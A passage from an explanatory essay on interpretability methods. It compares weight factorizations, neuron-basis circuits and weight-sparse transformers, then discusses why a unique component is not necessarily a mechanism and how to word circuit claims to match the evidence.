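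Some uses need more than this. Yan and colleagues suggest that the version of SWD without calibration data could be run at every training step to study how circuits develop. Following one unit through training would require successive factorizations to divide the matrix in the same way. SWD's fixed starting point could also make the units look more continuous than they are, because unit 205, for example, always starts at the same output coordinate. Researchers would have to vary the starting point at several training steps before drawing conclusions about development.

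Another reply is that several valid accounts can coexist. Méloux and colleagues give the example of Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. This reply works especially well for weight factorizations. The original network multiplies h by W directly and never computes zᵢ, so W·I and I·W divide the same calculation into different steps but give the same value for every number the network produces.

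The reply works less well for the networks that Méloux and colleagues studied, because the neurons in those networks do have activations. If a neuron computes AND under one explanation and OR under another, the two explanations conflict about a real part of the network. Méloux and colleagues count such explanations as incompatible because both are meant to explain the same behaviour at the same level of detail. An analyst who accepts several accounts should still say where they differ. For the 2-by-2 layer, one difference is how many units output 2 depends on.

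### Neurons as ready-made units

We may not need to factor W at all if the network's own neurons already give small circuits. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. About 200 MLP neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores, both when the researchers kept only those neurons and when they removed them. These circuits were about as small as those built from sparse autoencoder features.

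Arora and colleagues attribute the result partly to the choice of coordinates. They used the neurons' activations just before the output matrix, where the architecture fixes the coordinates. Earlier work had often used the MLP's output, which gave circuits about 100 times larger. The result also required a better method for ranking neurons. With the older method, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than autoencoder circuits, so a circuit's size depends on the ranking method as well as the units.

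Neurons correspond to the trivial factorization I·W of the MLP output matrix W, in which each unit reads one neuron and writes that neuron's row of W. In GPT-2 Small, this gives 769 connections per unit, compared with an average of 768 for an SWD unit at 75% sparsity. At that sparsity, SWD therefore saves connections only if its circuits need fewer units than neuron circuits. Yan and colleagues' main comparisons do not include neurons, so it would be worth applying their selection procedure to the 3,072 neurons too. Arora and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison for every new sparse dictionary method.

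The advantage of neurons is that the analyst doesn't choose them, so another analyst will find the same ones. Changing a neuron's activation also changes a number that the network itself computes. In a test with 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", Arora and colleagues found one neuron that could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

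Using neurons as the units doesn't make the circuit unique, since the XOR network had 85 perfect circuits even with its neurons fixed. Arora and colleagues also say that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their circuit for the Dallas question had 257 neurons, from which they selected 23 by hand because the descriptions were especially meaningful. Another analyst might select different neurons and explain the circuit differently.

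### Training with sparse weights

Another way to avoid factoring is to train the network with sparse weights. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports circuits about 16 times smaller than those of dense models with the same loss. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The units are the network's own neurons and channels, so there is no second factorization to consider.

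One circuit, with nine connections, determines whether a Python string closes with a single or double quotation mark. An early MLP has one neuron that detects quotation marks and another that distinguishes the two types, and a later attention head copies the type to the end of the string. The circuit's main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so the researchers could check what else these components do.

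Another circuit supports a stronger kind of claim because researchers used it to correctly predict a new failure, which is better evidence for a mechanism than a high sufficiency score on familiar examples. The circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model use too few closing brackets. This happened in both the full model and the isolated circuit, and similarly capable dense models made the same mistake.

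Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to interpret single weights. They set one weight to zero, found the places in a text where this changed the predictions most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. A weight passed if its rule also predicted where the weight mattered in new text.

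| Model | Nonzero weights that passed reliably |
|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 0.4% |

The sparse models did much better, although most of their nonzero weights still failed. The percentages also depend on which language model writes the rules, but the four models ranked in the same order with every rule-writing model the researchers tried. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that a successful rule describes when a weight matters, not what it computes.

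The main disadvantage of sparse training is that the resulting models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. The OpenAI researchers who trained them do not expect this approach to reach the most capable models. Some units still mix several concepts. A sparse model is also a new network, so its circuits do not necessarily explain an existing dense one. The researchers have linked the two kinds of model with learned translations between their activations, but call the results preliminary.

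Sparse training does not guarantee a unique circuit either. When Sheng and Fu repeatedly extracted circuits from the same 75% sparse model, the overlap between groups of connections was about 0.8, only slightly higher than the overlap of about 0.76 between random selections of the same size.

### Unique components that are not mechanisms

Uniqueness would not be enough to show that a unit is a mechanism either. The SVD of W = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] is unique, and it gives these two rank-one matrices:

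[[0.72, 1.17], [0.45, 0.72]] and [[0.28, −0.17], [−0.45, 0.28]].

In this layer, input 2 has no effect on output 1. But the first SVD unit contributes 0.45h₂ to output 1, and the second contributes −0.45h₂, which cancels it. Removing either unit therefore makes output 1 depend on input 2. The division into these two units is unique, but it represents a zero in the matrix as two contributions that cancel.

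The SVD can also change when the network's function doesn't. For example, we can move LayerNorm's learned scales into the rows of the next matrix without changing what GPT-2 computes. That matrix generally has a different SVD with the scales than without them. An analyst could therefore get two different sets of units for the same layer by storing the scales differently, even though each set is unique for its version of the matrix.

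An exact sparse factorization does not have this problem. If no scale is zero, moving the scales into W only rescales the rows of A, so the zeros stay in place and each unit still does the same thing. But sparse factors can depend on other arbitrary choices, such as the coordinates of the residual stream. With any method, an analyst should check whether rewriting the network without changing its function changes the units.

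SVD components can still be useful as circuit units. NaNA, a method from Yan and colleagues, can recover a model's prediction from a small number of them. This is evidence that the selected components affect the prediction, but neither their usefulness nor their uniqueness shows that the network's computation divides into those components.

To show that it does, an analyst needs evidence they did not use to choose the units. The unit could predict the model's behaviour on new kinds of input, as the bracket circuit did. Evidence could also come from finding the same unit under several dissimilar constraints, such as a limit on nonzero entries and a limit on the number of units each input needs.

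### Wording for different levels of evidence

These differences should show in the wording of a circuit claim.

| Evidence | Suitable wording |
|---|---|
| High sufficiency and necessity in one fit | "In this factorization, keeping these units preserves the behaviour" |
| A measured change to the original W | "Subtracting this matrix from W has this effect on these prompts" |
| Equally good fits with different units | "This budget does not determine the units, and this is one possible circuit" |
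| A group with the same sum in every fit, but different units | "The fits agree on what the group does, but not on how to divide it" |
| A unit that returns from many different starts | "Fits with these settings reliably find a unit with these connections" |
| A proof that AB is essentially unique | "AB has no other factorization within this budget" |
| A reproducible unit that also predicts behaviour on new inputs | "The layer probably uses this unit to do X" |

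The wording for a proof includes AB because a proof about that product does not cover other approximations of W. The last row includes "probably" because another set of units could lead to the same predictions.

A claim should also include the details needed to repeat it. Sheng and Fu recommend stating the kind of circuit, the extraction method, the rules for scoring components and breaking ties, and the result a random comparison would give. For a weight factorization, the claim should also state the number of units, the budget, the starting point, the calibration text and the coordinates. It is better to identify a unit by its read and write vectors than by its number, because the number has no meaning outside one fit.

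The published evidence on unit 205 supports the claim that, in one fit, SWD found a read vector that can be used to make "down" more likely relative to "left" after this prompt, with little effect on seven others. Yan and colleagues do not claim that GPT-2 has a unit for opposites. That claim would need tests on many other word pairs and evidence that SWD recovers the same unit from a different starting point.
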